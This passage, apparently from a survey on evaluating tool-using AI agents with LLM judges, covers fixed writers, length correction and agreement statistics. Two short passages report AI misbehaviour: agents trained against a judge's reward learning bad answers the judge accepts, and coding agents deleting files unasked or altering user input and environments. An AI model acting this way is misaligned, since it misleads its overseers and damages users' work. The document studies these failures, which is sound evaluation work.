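Agent A's score rises from 80 to 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 88, and agent B's from 50 to 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. In general, the writer multiplies every gap by 1 − f, here 0.6. The number of tasks needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so this evaluation would need about 2.8 times as many tasks if the noise stayed the same.

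The agents' ranking can change if the writer fills some gaps more easily than others. Suppose agent A gathers 70% of the needed information and misses only live data, such as tomorrow's forecast, which the writer can't know. Agent B gathers 60% and misses only general facts, such as the capital of Jamaica, and the writer fills in half of those. A stays at 70%, and B rises to 80%. This is the interaction term from the score model, and fixing the writer doesn't cancel it. In the 2025 version of *ToolGrad*, the models differed less in response quality than in tool success. Gap-filling would produce that pattern, although the two measures may not have comparable scales.

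An evaluator can restrict the writer to evidence that has already been collected. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes a research agent in which one component collects evidence and another then writes the report. The writer has no browsing tools and is told to treat the collected evidence as its only source of facts. It can't run new searches, but it can still use what it learned in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash often broke a similar instruction in experiments by Sethi and colleagues. An evaluator can test for this by giving the writer some empty traces. The share of questions it still answers estimates how much it fills in without evidence, and a judge that sees the trace can mark those answers as unsupported.

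Report quality depends on the writing procedure as well as the model. When the FS-Researcher writer produced a whole report in one go, the report tended to read like a list of facts with little analysis. The writer now makes an outline, writes one section per session and checks each section against a list of requirements. Fixing the writer therefore means fixing its prompt, procedure and budget too.

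Length can still vary, because an agent with a long trace gives the writer more to report. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents on everyday and work tasks, compared 12 systems. Systems that took more steps tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.76), as did those that wrote longer reports (0.60). GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86.2 steps per task, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11.0. Longer reports should score higher if they contain more of the required evidence, but length alone wasn't enough. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 43.1% with reports of about 12,100 characters, while Hy4 Preview scored 49.7% with about 10,000.

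Even if one writer had produced all those reports, the more thorough agents would probably still have had longer ones. A judge with a length bias would then overrate or underrate their evidence, depending on the direction of its bias. A word limit for the writer removes most of this problem but forces the writer to leave out more of what a thorough agent found.

The writer may also come from the judge's model family, as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 did. Any preference the judge has for the writer's text cancels out if it is equal for every agent, but it may vary. A response based on a poor trace can consist largely of the writer's own general remarks, which a judge that favours familiar text may overrate more than a list of figures from a tool. An agent from the writer's family could also gain if the writer can interpret its notes and search queries more easily. The safest choice is a writer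 from a family that includes neither the judge nor any of the agents. Where that isn't possible, an evaluator can repeat the comparison with a second writer and check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

Finally, a developer choosing a product also needs scores for the agent's own responses, because those are what users read. Subtracting the fixed-writer score from the agent's own score shows how much the agent's writing adds. In the first illustration, agent B scores 78 with its own writing and 70 with the fixed writer, a difference of 8 points, of which 4 come from skill and 4 from the judge's preference. In a real evaluation only the 8 would be visible, and separating the two parts would take human ratings or another independent measure of quality.

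Using a saved trace also excludes any tool calls the agent would have made while writing. If an agent notices mid-draft that it has no exchange rate, it can make another call, but a separate writer working from the finished trace can only report that the rate is missing.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have given several writers the same saved traces and compared the resulting scores, so it is unknown how much the writer affects evaluations of tool-using agents.

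Such a study wouldn't be difficult. With five agents and 100 tasks there would be 500 traces. Four writers would turn them into 2,000 responses, and three judges would give 6,000 scores. To measure the interaction between two agents and two writers, the researchers would calculate:

(S_A1 − S_B1) − (S_A2 − S_B2)

Here S_A1 is agent A's average score with writer 1. If agent A beats agent B by 10 points with writer 1 and by 4 with writer 2, the interaction is 6 points. A ranking based on one writer could then be wrong for agents within a few points of each other. Comparing the judges' average scores for each writer would show which judges favour which writers. A preference shared by all three judges would be indistinguishable from a difference in the writers' skill, so this study would also need human ratings.

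The closest published test changed the writer but ranked judges instead of agents. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* measures how well judges pick a correct answer over a flawed one. For 200 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote GPT-4o's flawed answers, while the questions, correct answers, types of error and prompts stayed the same. GPT-4o rated the flaws in both sets as about equally subtle, at 3.88 and 3.82. All seven judges did worse on Claude's versions, by 17.8 points on average and by up to 40 on factual errors, but their ranking stayed largely the same. This fits the score model, in which a new writer changes the absolute scores much more than the differences between them.

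One small experiment held some of the evidence fixed. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) ran each of two supervision systems on two base models. In one system, ordinary code calculates a risk score and the language model only explains it, so both models had the same score. Five people rated the outputs without knowing which model or system had produced them. But there were only 12 outputs, from three scenarios, which is too few to estimate a writer's effect.

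*ReviewGrounder* (2026) tried three different models as the drafter in a system of agents that reviews scientific papers. The total score over eight criteria was 10.77 with Phi-4-14B, 10.64 with Qwen3-4B and 10.59 with Phi-4-7B. Removing the component that analyses a paper's results lowered the score to 10.09. In this system, losing a source of evidence lowered the score several times as much as switching the drafter. However, the drafter was part of a running system and didn't work from saved traces. A test in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) has a more obvious problem, because the version with a single writer also drops two of the planning components. Its lower score could come from either change.

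### Alternatives to a fixed writer

Evaluators have several other ways to reduce the writer's influence, and they remove different parts of the score:

| Design | What it removes | What can still differ between agents |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed writer | Writer's skill and the judge's preference for it | Gap-filling, length |
| Trace only | The response | Inputs and notes in the agent's own words |
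| Same model in every condition | Most of the model's skill and the judge's preference for it | Prompt, style, length |
| One style for all responses | Part of the style | Content, omissions, changes made by the rewriter |
| Length regression | The estimated effect of length | Everything else about the writing |

### Using the same model in every condition

A developer often wants to know whether a new prompt, memory or set of tools improves an existing agent. The simplest design is then to run the same model with and without the change. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, did this for AI companions. They wrote a prompt called Reconsider, which tells a companion how to decide whether to mention something it remembers about the user. Five models each responded to 80 invented scenarios twice, once with Reconsider and once with brief baseline instructions. Two judges, GPT-6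 Pro and Fable 5.1, then compared the 400 pairs without knowing which model or prompt lay behind them. GPT-6 Pro preferred Reconsider by a net 15.3 percentage points and Fable 5.1 by 22.8. (The companions used no tools, since each prompt already contained the user's history.)

Both responses in a pair came from the same model, so a general preference for that model's text couldn't favour either one. But the prompt may change the style, so a preference for a certain style could still favour one of them. The Reconsider responses were 21% shorter on average, and the prompt also contained general advice on conversation.

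Guo and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison for two of the models, with a control prompt that kept the general advice and left out only the parts about memory. DeepSeek's responses with the full prompt had originally won by a net 41.2 points under GPT-6 Pro and 35.0 under Fable 5.1. Against the new control, they won by 10.0 and 8.8. Much of the original advantage seems to come from the general advice rather than the rules about memory. Part of the drop may be due to chance, because the researchers picked DeepSeek for having the largest original gain.

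The judges also disagreed most about GPT's responses. GPT-6 Pro slightly preferred the baseline (by 6.2 points), and Fable 5.1 preferred Reconsider (by 17.5). When both judges picked a winner, they picked different ones in 51% of the GPT pairs and 28% of the others. On separate ratings from 1 to 5, each judge gave relatively higher scores to its own company's models. Guo and colleagues don't rank the five models by those ratings, and they point out that a comparison of two judges can't show which one is biased.

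*NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent of the same name that uses a large knowledge base and a simulator to answer research questions about running language models efficiently. The agent and all its competitors ran on GPT-5.5 with the same documents and task instructions. Two judges from different model families scored the responses, and a third judge was used when their scores differed widely. The researchers also removed six scoring criteria that rewarded an agent for calling a tool whether or not it used the evidence correctly.

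One of their tests shows how much the instructions for the final answer can matter. In 14 tasks, an agent made a recommendation, received new evidence and decided whether to revise it. NoeVera scored 0.71 on the second answer, and a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls scored 0.46. When the researchers gave the standard agent NoeVera's instructions for writing the final answer, its score rose to 0.63, which closed about two-thirds of the gap with no change to the model or the search tools. The instructions include a template for revising a decision, so they improve the reasoning in the answer as well as its wording. But an evaluator who had held only the model constant would have credited the whole gap to better knowledge and organization.

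The gap between two agents may also depend on which model they share. With the simulator available to both, NoeVera beat the standard agent by 0.18 on GPT-5.5, 0.11 on GPT-4o and 0.09 on Llama 3.3 70B. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the model did both the research and the writing, so these results don't show that the writing caused the difference.

### Rewriting every response into one style

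A common rewrite starts from the agents' finished responses instead of their traces. It keeps each agent's choice of what to report, including its mistakes, and is meant to remove only the differences in style.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested whether this reduces self-preference by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in each pair in the same style. With a humorous style, measured self-preference fell from 2.0% to 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. More than half of the bias remained in both cases, perhaps because the judges were responding to the content, as the paper suggests, or because the rewrite left some of the original phrasing and structure in place.

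The rewriter must not change the content, and Zhou and colleagues guarded against this when they reworded exam answers in the judge's style. They first collected the judge's normal response to each question, without showing it the candidate answers. GPT-4.1 then rewrote both candidate answers in the style of that response. Its prompt told it to discard anything in the response that bore on which answer was right, to keep the judge's opinion out of the rewritten answers.

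Exam answers are short, so it is easy to mark the essential part and keep it unchanged in a rewrite. An agent's response is harder to handle, because the rewrite must keep every wrong figure and every caveat about a failed tool. A program can compare the figures before and after, but lost caveats are harder to detect automatically. A plain style with a fixed layout would probably be safer than a humorous or attractive one, which gives the rewriter a reason to add material.

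### Adjusting for length afterwards

Statistical correction leaves the responses alone and adjusts the scores. The best-known version comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. The researchers wanted to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this equation to the judge's preferences:

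P(m beats b) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (lenₘ − len_b) / sd ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The three parts inside the brackets are:

- θₘ − θ_b, the difference in quality between model m and baseline b.
- The length effect. The difference in length is divided by its standard deviation, and tanh flattens large values, so that going from 2,000 to 3,000 extra characters matters less than going from 0 to 1,000. φ is the strength of the effect for this model.
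- The difficulty of instruction x (γₓ), with ψ showing how strongly each model responds to it.

The corrected win rate leaves out the length effect and averages over the instructions:

Corrected win rate = 100 · average over x of logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

Suppose that a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.8. The length effect is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and logistic(0.61) gives a raw win rate of about 65%. The corrected rate is 50%. (These values are invented.)

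To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models to answer concisely, normally or in as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates:

| Model | Raw: concise, normal, detailed | Corrected: concise, normal, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, 15.7, 24.4 | 18.2, 25.3, 30.3 |

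The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral. Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by switching from concise to detailed answers, down from 15 before the correction, although some of its detailed answers may really have been better. Across 38 models, the correlation with human rankings on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A rise that large would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

A correction can also create new ways to cheat. A developer could truncate a model's answers to the questions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the low scores to length and raise the model's corrected win rate. Dubois and colleagues made this harder by adding a small penalty for large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to poor quality first.

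With tool-using agents, the larger danger is that the regression attributes part of the evidence's value to length, because longer responses may report more of the evidence.

Guha Neogi and colleagues used a similar correction in November 2026. For each system, they fitted an equation of this form, where L is the number of words in a response and u is an adjustment for the task:

score = β₀ + β₁ · log(L) + u + ε

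They then calculated each system's expected score at 1,240 words, or β₀ + β₁ · log(1240). The correction changed the scores by less than 0.01 and didn't change any rankings. The correlation between length and score was only 0.19, so there was little to correct. The systems all ran on GPT-5.5 with the same limit on output per call, which may have kept their lengths similar. Agents that write with different models could need a much larger correction, and it would be harder to tell padding from evidence in their responses.

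One improvement would be to count the trace-supported facts in each response and add that count to the equation. β₁ would then come closer to measuring how much extra words that report nothing new change the judge's score.

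## Comparisons of judge scores with human ratings

Holding the writer constant or adjusting for length removes some of a judge's errors. To find out how many remain, researchers usually have people grade some of the same work and compare their verdicts with the judge's. This is slow for tool-using agents. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of agents' work on desktop computers, which took 5 to 20 hours per task. Many studies therefore use only about 100 cases.

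### How to run the comparison

A careful comparison has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of runs from every agent under comparison.
2. Show annotators the user's request, the trace and the final response, but hide the judge's verdict and, if possible, the agent's name.
3. Have at least two people label each run without seeing each other's labels.
4. Measure how often they agree, then settle the disagreements by majority vote or discussion.
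5. Compare the judge's verdicts with the settled labels.

Agreement between annotators shows how well-defined the task is and provides a baseline for the judge's agreement with humans. It must be measured on labels made before any discussion. Wang and colleagues first had a reviewer comment on each annotator's labels, but reviewers struggled to give thorough feedback on such long runs. They then had the reviewer label the whole task alone, after which the software highlighted where the two sets of labels differed. This also produced the independent labels needed to measure agreement.

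Annotators were banned from using LLMs, and their work was checked for repetitive labels and suspicious working times. When annotators copy a model's answers, an LLM judge appears to agree with human ratings more than it does.

### Why 82% agreement can be poor

Suppose a judge and a human panel grade the same 100 episodes:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 76 | 4 | 80 |
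| Humans fail | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 82 episodes. That sounds good until one notices that a judge that passes everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes an episode. In the example, pₑ = 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74, so κ = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31. A kappa of 0 means the agreement is what chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

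Percentage agreement alone is therefore hard to interpret. For example, ToolEval's 87.1% agreement with human annotators on whether a solution passes would mean a kappa of 0.74 if the judge and the annotators each passed half of the solutions, but 0.60 if each passed 80%.

Sensitivity and specificity show which kind of mistake a judge makes, which kappa does not. Sensitivity is the share of good episodes that the judge passes, here 76 of 80, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad episodes that it fails, here 6 of 20, or 0.30. The other 14 bad episodes are false passes, which are a concern if an evaluator uses the judge to decide whether an agent is ready for release.

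Judges that give scores need other measures. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human one. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of n items:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a judge ranks five agents correctly except for swapping the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.90, but the judge has picked the wrong winner. Correlation also doesn't change when a judge overrates every agent by the same amount, which was one limit of ToolGrad's check against two volunteers. The mean absolute error does rise in that case, but it can be low for a judge that gives everything a middling score.

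### Correcting a judged pass rate

With sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), an evaluator can estimate the true pass rate p from the judge's pass rate q. The judge passes most good episodes and some bad ones:

q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p = (0.90 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, which is the human pass rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

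The formula has to recover 80% here, because the error rates came from these same 100 episodes. It becomes useful when the judge grades thousands of episodes that nobody has labelled. Suppose the judge passes 82.5% of a second agent's work. The corrected rate is 0.125 / 0.25, or 50%. The two agents' judged pass rates differ by only 7.5 points, while their corrected rates differ by 30, because this judge passes so many failures that it shrinks every gap to a quarter of its true size.

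Undoing that shrinkage also magnifies any error in the inputs. The specificity of 0.30 comes from only 20 failed episodes, of which the judge caught 6. The true value could plausibly be 0.15 or 0.50, which would give corrected pass rates of 50% and 89%, respectively. Estimating the specificity to within about 10 points would take around 80 failed episodes, or 400 total episodes at this failure rate.

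If the labelled episodes are a random sample of the ones the judge graded, there is a simpler correction:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all episodes + average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

This gives 90% − 10% = 80%, with a standard error of about 4.1 points if the full set is very large. The 100 human labels alone give 80% with a standard error of 4.0 points, so in this form the judge's thousands of extra verdicts don't make the estimate more precise. A judge would have to be considerably better than this one to reduce the number of human labels needed.

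Either correction is reliable only if the labelled sample resembles the episodes being scored, the human labels are right, and the judge's model, prompt and settings stay the same. The formula that uses sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) also works only if Se + Sp is well above 1, because a judge whose sum is exactly 1 passes good and bad work equally often.

The condition most likely to fail is that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every agent. Both self-preference and training can make the rates differ. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using agent with a reward that included a score for the quality of its final answer, and used a Qwen3-235B model as the judge. An agent trained this way may learn to give bad answers that the judge accepts. False passes would then be more common than in any sample labelled before training. It is safest to label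 a separate sample for each agent, and a new one whenever the agent changes.

### A judge that fails good work

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) tested agents that read photographs, charts and screenshots and then act on them through tools, for example by putting the right products in a shopping cart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the runs from the conversation, the images, and the tool calls with their results. It passed a run only if the work met five criteria, such as accurate information and no unwanted side effects.

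Three experts independently labelled 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The average kappa between two experts was 0.78. Their majority vote served as the reference for four possible judges:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Good runs failed | Bad runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 7% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 27% | 4% |
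| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 41% | 4% |

Qwen and Claude agree with human ratings almost equally well, but Qwen is more likely to pass bad work and Claude is more likely to fail good work. Ma and colleagues prefer Claude because it rarely passes bad work, and they advise readers to treat their reported success rates as a lower bound.

The correction formula gives a rough idea of how much the judge's errors affect success rates. As the judge, Claude passed 32 of the 44 runs that humans passed (a sensitivity of 0.73) and failed 54 of the 56 that humans failed (a specificity of 0.96). Correcting for these error rates raises the success rate of the best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, from 48.8% to about 65%, but leaves the weakest, Qwen 3.5-4B, at 11.6%. Qwen has few good runs for the judge to fail wrongly and many bad runs that it could pass wrongly, so the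 two kinds of error cancel out.

The 65% estimate is uncertain. It would fall to 56% if the judge's sensitivity were 0.85, which is about the highest value consistent with 32 out of 44. The calculation also assumes that the judge treats all agents alike. Still, based on the human labels, a strict judge may explain one of the paper's main findings, that even the best model succeeds less than half the time.

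A Qwen judge gave Qwen agents success rates 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but gave other agents rates only 1.3 points higher. A single correction for all agents would leave Qwen agents with an advantage, so each agent would need its own.

Comparing the judge's kappa of 0.71 with the experts' 0.78 also slightly favors the judge, because a majority vote cancels out individual slips and is therefore easier to match than one expert's labels. Comparing the judge with each expert separately would make the two figures comparable. Ma and colleagues also used agreement with human experts to choose the judge. If a candidate wins partly by luck, its score on that sample will be too high, and a fresh sample would give a fairer estimate. With 100 runs, an agreement of 86% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 78% to 92%, so the order of the top three judges is weak evidence of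 which is best.

### An average that hides two weak criteria

Wang and colleagues have far more data, with over 67,000 labels for 305 tasks and 2,814 subgoals. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning.

The measure of agreement here is macro-F1. For one label, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct, and R is the share of the label's true cases that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

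| | Subgoal targeted | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |

The judge's average score of 82.0 is a poor summary of its performance on any of the four criteria. It is close to human level at identifying which subgoal a step targets and whether the step completes it, but it is poor at recognizing infeasible subgoals. Annotators labelled 15.3% of cases as infeasible, compared with 5.1% for the judge. A judge that called everything feasible would score about 46 on this criterion, so the judge's 61.9 is a weak result.

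More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol worse at judging feasibility. With no reasoning, it scored 67.5 on feasibility and 74.8 on average. Maximum reasoning lowered the feasibility score by 5.6 points but raised the average by 7.2, so an evaluator who tuned the judge on the average alone would miss the drop.

Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than completion. For example, a menu option can seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. The agreement between human labelers partly supports this, with a kappa of 0.85 for feasibility and 0.87 for progress, compared with 0.94 for completion. But two people still agreed with each other much more than the judge agreed with them.

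The problem has a limited effect on the benchmark's ranking because humans decided which subgoals were feasible. The judge's progress labels matter more for the paper's analysis of which actions, such as clicking or dragging, tend to fail, so those results call for more caution than the ranking.

Errors on single subgoals can also distort the ranking, which reports the share of tasks in which an agent completed every feasible subgoal. The judge labels 94.1% of subgoals correctly, against 95.6% for a second human. A task has 9.2 subgoals on average, so if the judge's errors were independent, it would label every subgoal correctly in about 57% of tasks (0.941 to the power of 9.2). The true figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in difficult runs. Wang and colleagues checked a different measure, the percentage of subgoals completed per task. The judge's estimate was off by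 7 points on average, but even a small error can change whether a task counts as complete. The top five models are within 3 points of one another, so their order is uncertain.

### A human yardstick that no judge can beat

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2025) builds a benchmark from real requests to a Chinese map service. Three annotators scored 100 conversations with a GPT-5.1 travel agent from 1 to 5 on planning, use of the retrieved information, presentation, and how well the agent questioned the user. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, differed from the human scores by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.48 between humans, so it seems slightly worse than a person.

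The judge's error is its distance from each annotator, while the human figure is each annotator's distance from the median of all three. If the annotators give 3, 4 and 5, their distances from the median are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. Their distances from one another are 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33. With three ratings, the second average is always twice the first, so the annotators differed from one another by about 0.96 points on average.

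The median is also the score with the smallest total distance to the three ratings, so the lowest possible error was 0.48, which a judge could reach only by always giving the median. Gemini's error of 0.52 means its scores were, on average, at most about 0.12 points from the median.

The judge's agreement with the human ratings is almost suspiciously good for a task on which people disagree by nearly a full point. This may be because the conversations were too similar. The judge's average score for GPT-5.1 on these multi-turn tasks works out to about 4.0. If the human median was also usually 4, a judge that gave every conversation a 4 would have agreed just as closely. Conversations from several agents of different quality would be a harder test, and a rank correlation would show whether the judge could tell better conversations from worse ones.

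Cheng and colleagues also use a second judge to catch scores that are too generous. It lowered 50 of 1,500 scores, and when the researchers read those 50 conversations, they found mostly hallucinations that the first judge had missed. The second judge's corrections are therefore usually justified, but the researchers would need to read a sample of the other 1,450 conversations to estimate how many hallucinations both judges missed.

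### Agreement depends on the question

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives phone agents incomplete requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent has to find the restaurant in the user's past activity and ask for the time and the number of guests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checks each requirement, whether the agent asked for everything it needed, and whether its questions were necessary. Human annotators labelled 100 runs.

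The table compares their results with the two human checks in Ma and colleagues' study, where a judge also assessed the language model that played the user.

| What the judge decided | Study | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole task succeeded | Ning and colleagues | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Whether the agent asked for a missing detail | Ning and colleagues | 95.2% | 0.90 |
| Whether the work met one requirement | Ning and colleagues | 95.7% | 0.89 |
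| Whether a question was necessary | Ning and colleagues | 93.9% | 0.82 |
| Whether the agent did everything correctly | Ma and colleagues | 86% | 0.71 |
| Whether the simulated user behaved plausibly | Ma and colleagues | 77% | 0.14 |

Ning and colleagues' judge has an easier task because it is given the intended restaurant, time and number of guests. It mostly compares what the agent did with a stated answer. A judge of "plausible behaviour" has no such answer to compare against. The annotator found fault with 10 of the 100 simulated users, and this judge found fault with 21, including only 4 of the annotator's 10. If the judge had passed every user, its agreement with the annotator would have risen from 77% to 90%, but its kappa would have fallen to 0. Only one person labelled the simulated users, so it is unknown how well two people would have agreed.

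Ning and colleagues' results are also somewhat reassuring about all-or-nothing verdicts. Their tasks have about five requirements each, and the judge agrees with humans on 95.7% of these requirements. If its errors were independent, it would get every requirement right in only about 80% of tasks, yet its task verdicts were right 97.0% of the time. Errors may cluster in the same tasks, and many don't change the verdict because the agent has already failed the task for another reason. The second explanation applies less to OSWorld-Pro, where the best agents complete about three-quarters of the tasks and one wrong label is more likely to change the verdict.

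Some evaluations combine an LLM's judgments with checks by a program. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures 11 kinds of misbehaviour in coding agents. Programs detect seven, such as deleting a file without being asked. An LLM judge decides the other four: whether the agent read the right files, made needless changes to its environment, wasted computing resources or failed to do the task.

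According to the paper's abstract, agents misread dependencies in up to 98.5% of cases, altered the user's input in 50.5% and compromised the environment in 53%. A program produced the figure for altered input, but the other two come from the judge, so they are only as reliable as the judge is on those questions. High agreement with human raters on whether an agent finished its task would be weak evidence that the judge can recognize a needless change to the environment.

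### When people and judges are wrong together

Ma and colleagues gave their annotators the same prompts, success criteria and records of database changes as the judge. This is the right way to test whether a judge applies its rubric correctly, because any disagreement must come from how the annotators and the judge read the same material. But if the rubric is wrong, careful annotators will make the same mistakes as the judge. For example, a hotel agent in Laskar and colleagues' voice study sensibly asked for dates before searching. If the rubric required an immediate search, human annotators and an LLM judge would both fail that agent.

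A judge's verdicts can't be better than the criteria it receives, and faulty criteria are common enough that people need to check for them. Before Ma and colleagues finalized their benchmark, human reviewers examined 300 automatically generated scenarios. They corrected about 50 and discarded 42, so nearly a third had a problem. Ning and colleagues had experts carry out each task in the phone simulator to confirm that it was possible and that its rubric was right.

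Annotators may also share a judge's biases. People can prefer tidy formatting, and a confident closing message can convince them that an agent finished its work. If the judge and the annotators both pass a failed run for these reasons, their agreement rises even though the verdict is wrong. Having annotators label the tool use before they read the final response would reduce this risk.

To test the rubric itself, an evaluator could show a second group of people only the request and the result, and ask whether they would accept the work. If the first group agrees with the judge and the second doesn't, the rubric is probably flawed.

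## Comparisons of judge verdicts with known correct outcomes

Human raters can miss the same errors as a judge and agree with its wrong verdicts. Tool use allows a stricter check than free text does, because tools have fixed names, required inputs and effects that remain after the conversation ends. For example, if an airline's policy forbids a cancellation, the reservation should still be in the database when the agent finishes.

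A rule can check either the agent's tool calls or their result. For the Tokyo question, it can compare the calls with a stored list that contains the forecast tool and the conversion tool. For a refund, it can compare the final database with a stored correct copy. Someone has to prepare each stored answer, but scoring another thousand runs then takes almost no extra work. Researchers can also create a known outcome by inserting an error into good work, then test whether the judge detects it.

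### Six judges and 3,808 workflows

Verma and colleagues used stored lists of tool calls for AgentJudgeBench. A pipeline generated 3,808 workflows in 15 business fields, such as IT support and contract management. Each workflow has a user's request, 8 to 19 available tools and a correct sequence of 2 to 5 calls. In some workflows, each call depends on the one before, while in others several independent calls feed into a final one. Every request comes in easy, medium and hard versions. The harder versions leave more unsaid, but the correct calls stay the same.

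Five models, from the small SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, proposed tool calls for these requests. (The tools never ran, so there were no results or final responses to judge.) Six judges then graded about 53,600 sets of calls, once with the correct calls in the prompt and once without. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, and a program scored the same criteria by rule:

- Tool selection: 1 minus the number of missing and extra tools divided by the number of expected tools, with a minimum of 0.
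- Inputs: 1 for a call with exactly the expected input names, 0.5 if it has extra ones and 0 if any are missing, averaged over the calls.
- Order: the share of expected positions that hold the right tool.
- Coverage: the share of expected tools that appear anywhere.

The input rule checks only the names of inputs, and the judges are also instructed to ignore their values. A call that requests the forecast for Kyoto instead of Tokyo would get full marks, so the study doesn't show whether judges detect wrong values.

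The measure of a judge's accuracy is its alignment with the rule:

alignment = 100 · average over records of [ ¼ Σₘ (1 − |pₘ − ℓₘ|) ]

Here pₘ is the rule's score on criterion m, and ℓₘ is the judge's. In one record, a bank customer asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual, given their normal spending. The stored answer checks the timing, then the amount, and then combines the two into one score. Llama 3.3 70B proposed the same three calls but checked the amount first. QwQ-32B was the judge:

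| Criterion | Rule | Judge | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matches average 0.833, for an alignment of 83.3%. But the judge is arguably right, because the two checks don't depend on each other and their order wouldn't matter to a sensible reviewer. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that both readings are defensible, so some of the misalignment in their results comes from the rule.

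### The narrow band on hard requests

Alignment fell as the requests became harder, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast without a reference. Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without a reference, all six judges averaged between 77% and 82%, whatever their size, though individual pairs of judge and agent ranged from 69.0% to 84.6%. They interpret the 77% to 82% range as a ceiling set mainly by the difficulty of the task, which a more capable judge can't overcome.

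A simple baseline makes the band less impressive. For a judge that gives full marks to everything, the match on each criterion is 1 − |p − 1|, which equals p. Its alignment is therefore just the agent's average score under the rule. Here is that baseline for hard requests, next to the average of the six real judges without a reference:

| Agent | Always full marks | Six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 84.3% |
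| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 70.6% |

On average, the judges beat the baseline by only about 3 points, and they didn't beat it for the best agent. The judges' scores mostly reflect how good the agents' tool calls were.

The prompt is partly responsible, because it sets a default score of 1.0 unless there is a clear violation. Changing the default to 0.5 raised alignment by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but by no more than 1.0 for the other three agents. An evaluator who expects a lot of bad work should avoid a prompt with a high default score.

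### Judges that did worse with the answer in front of them

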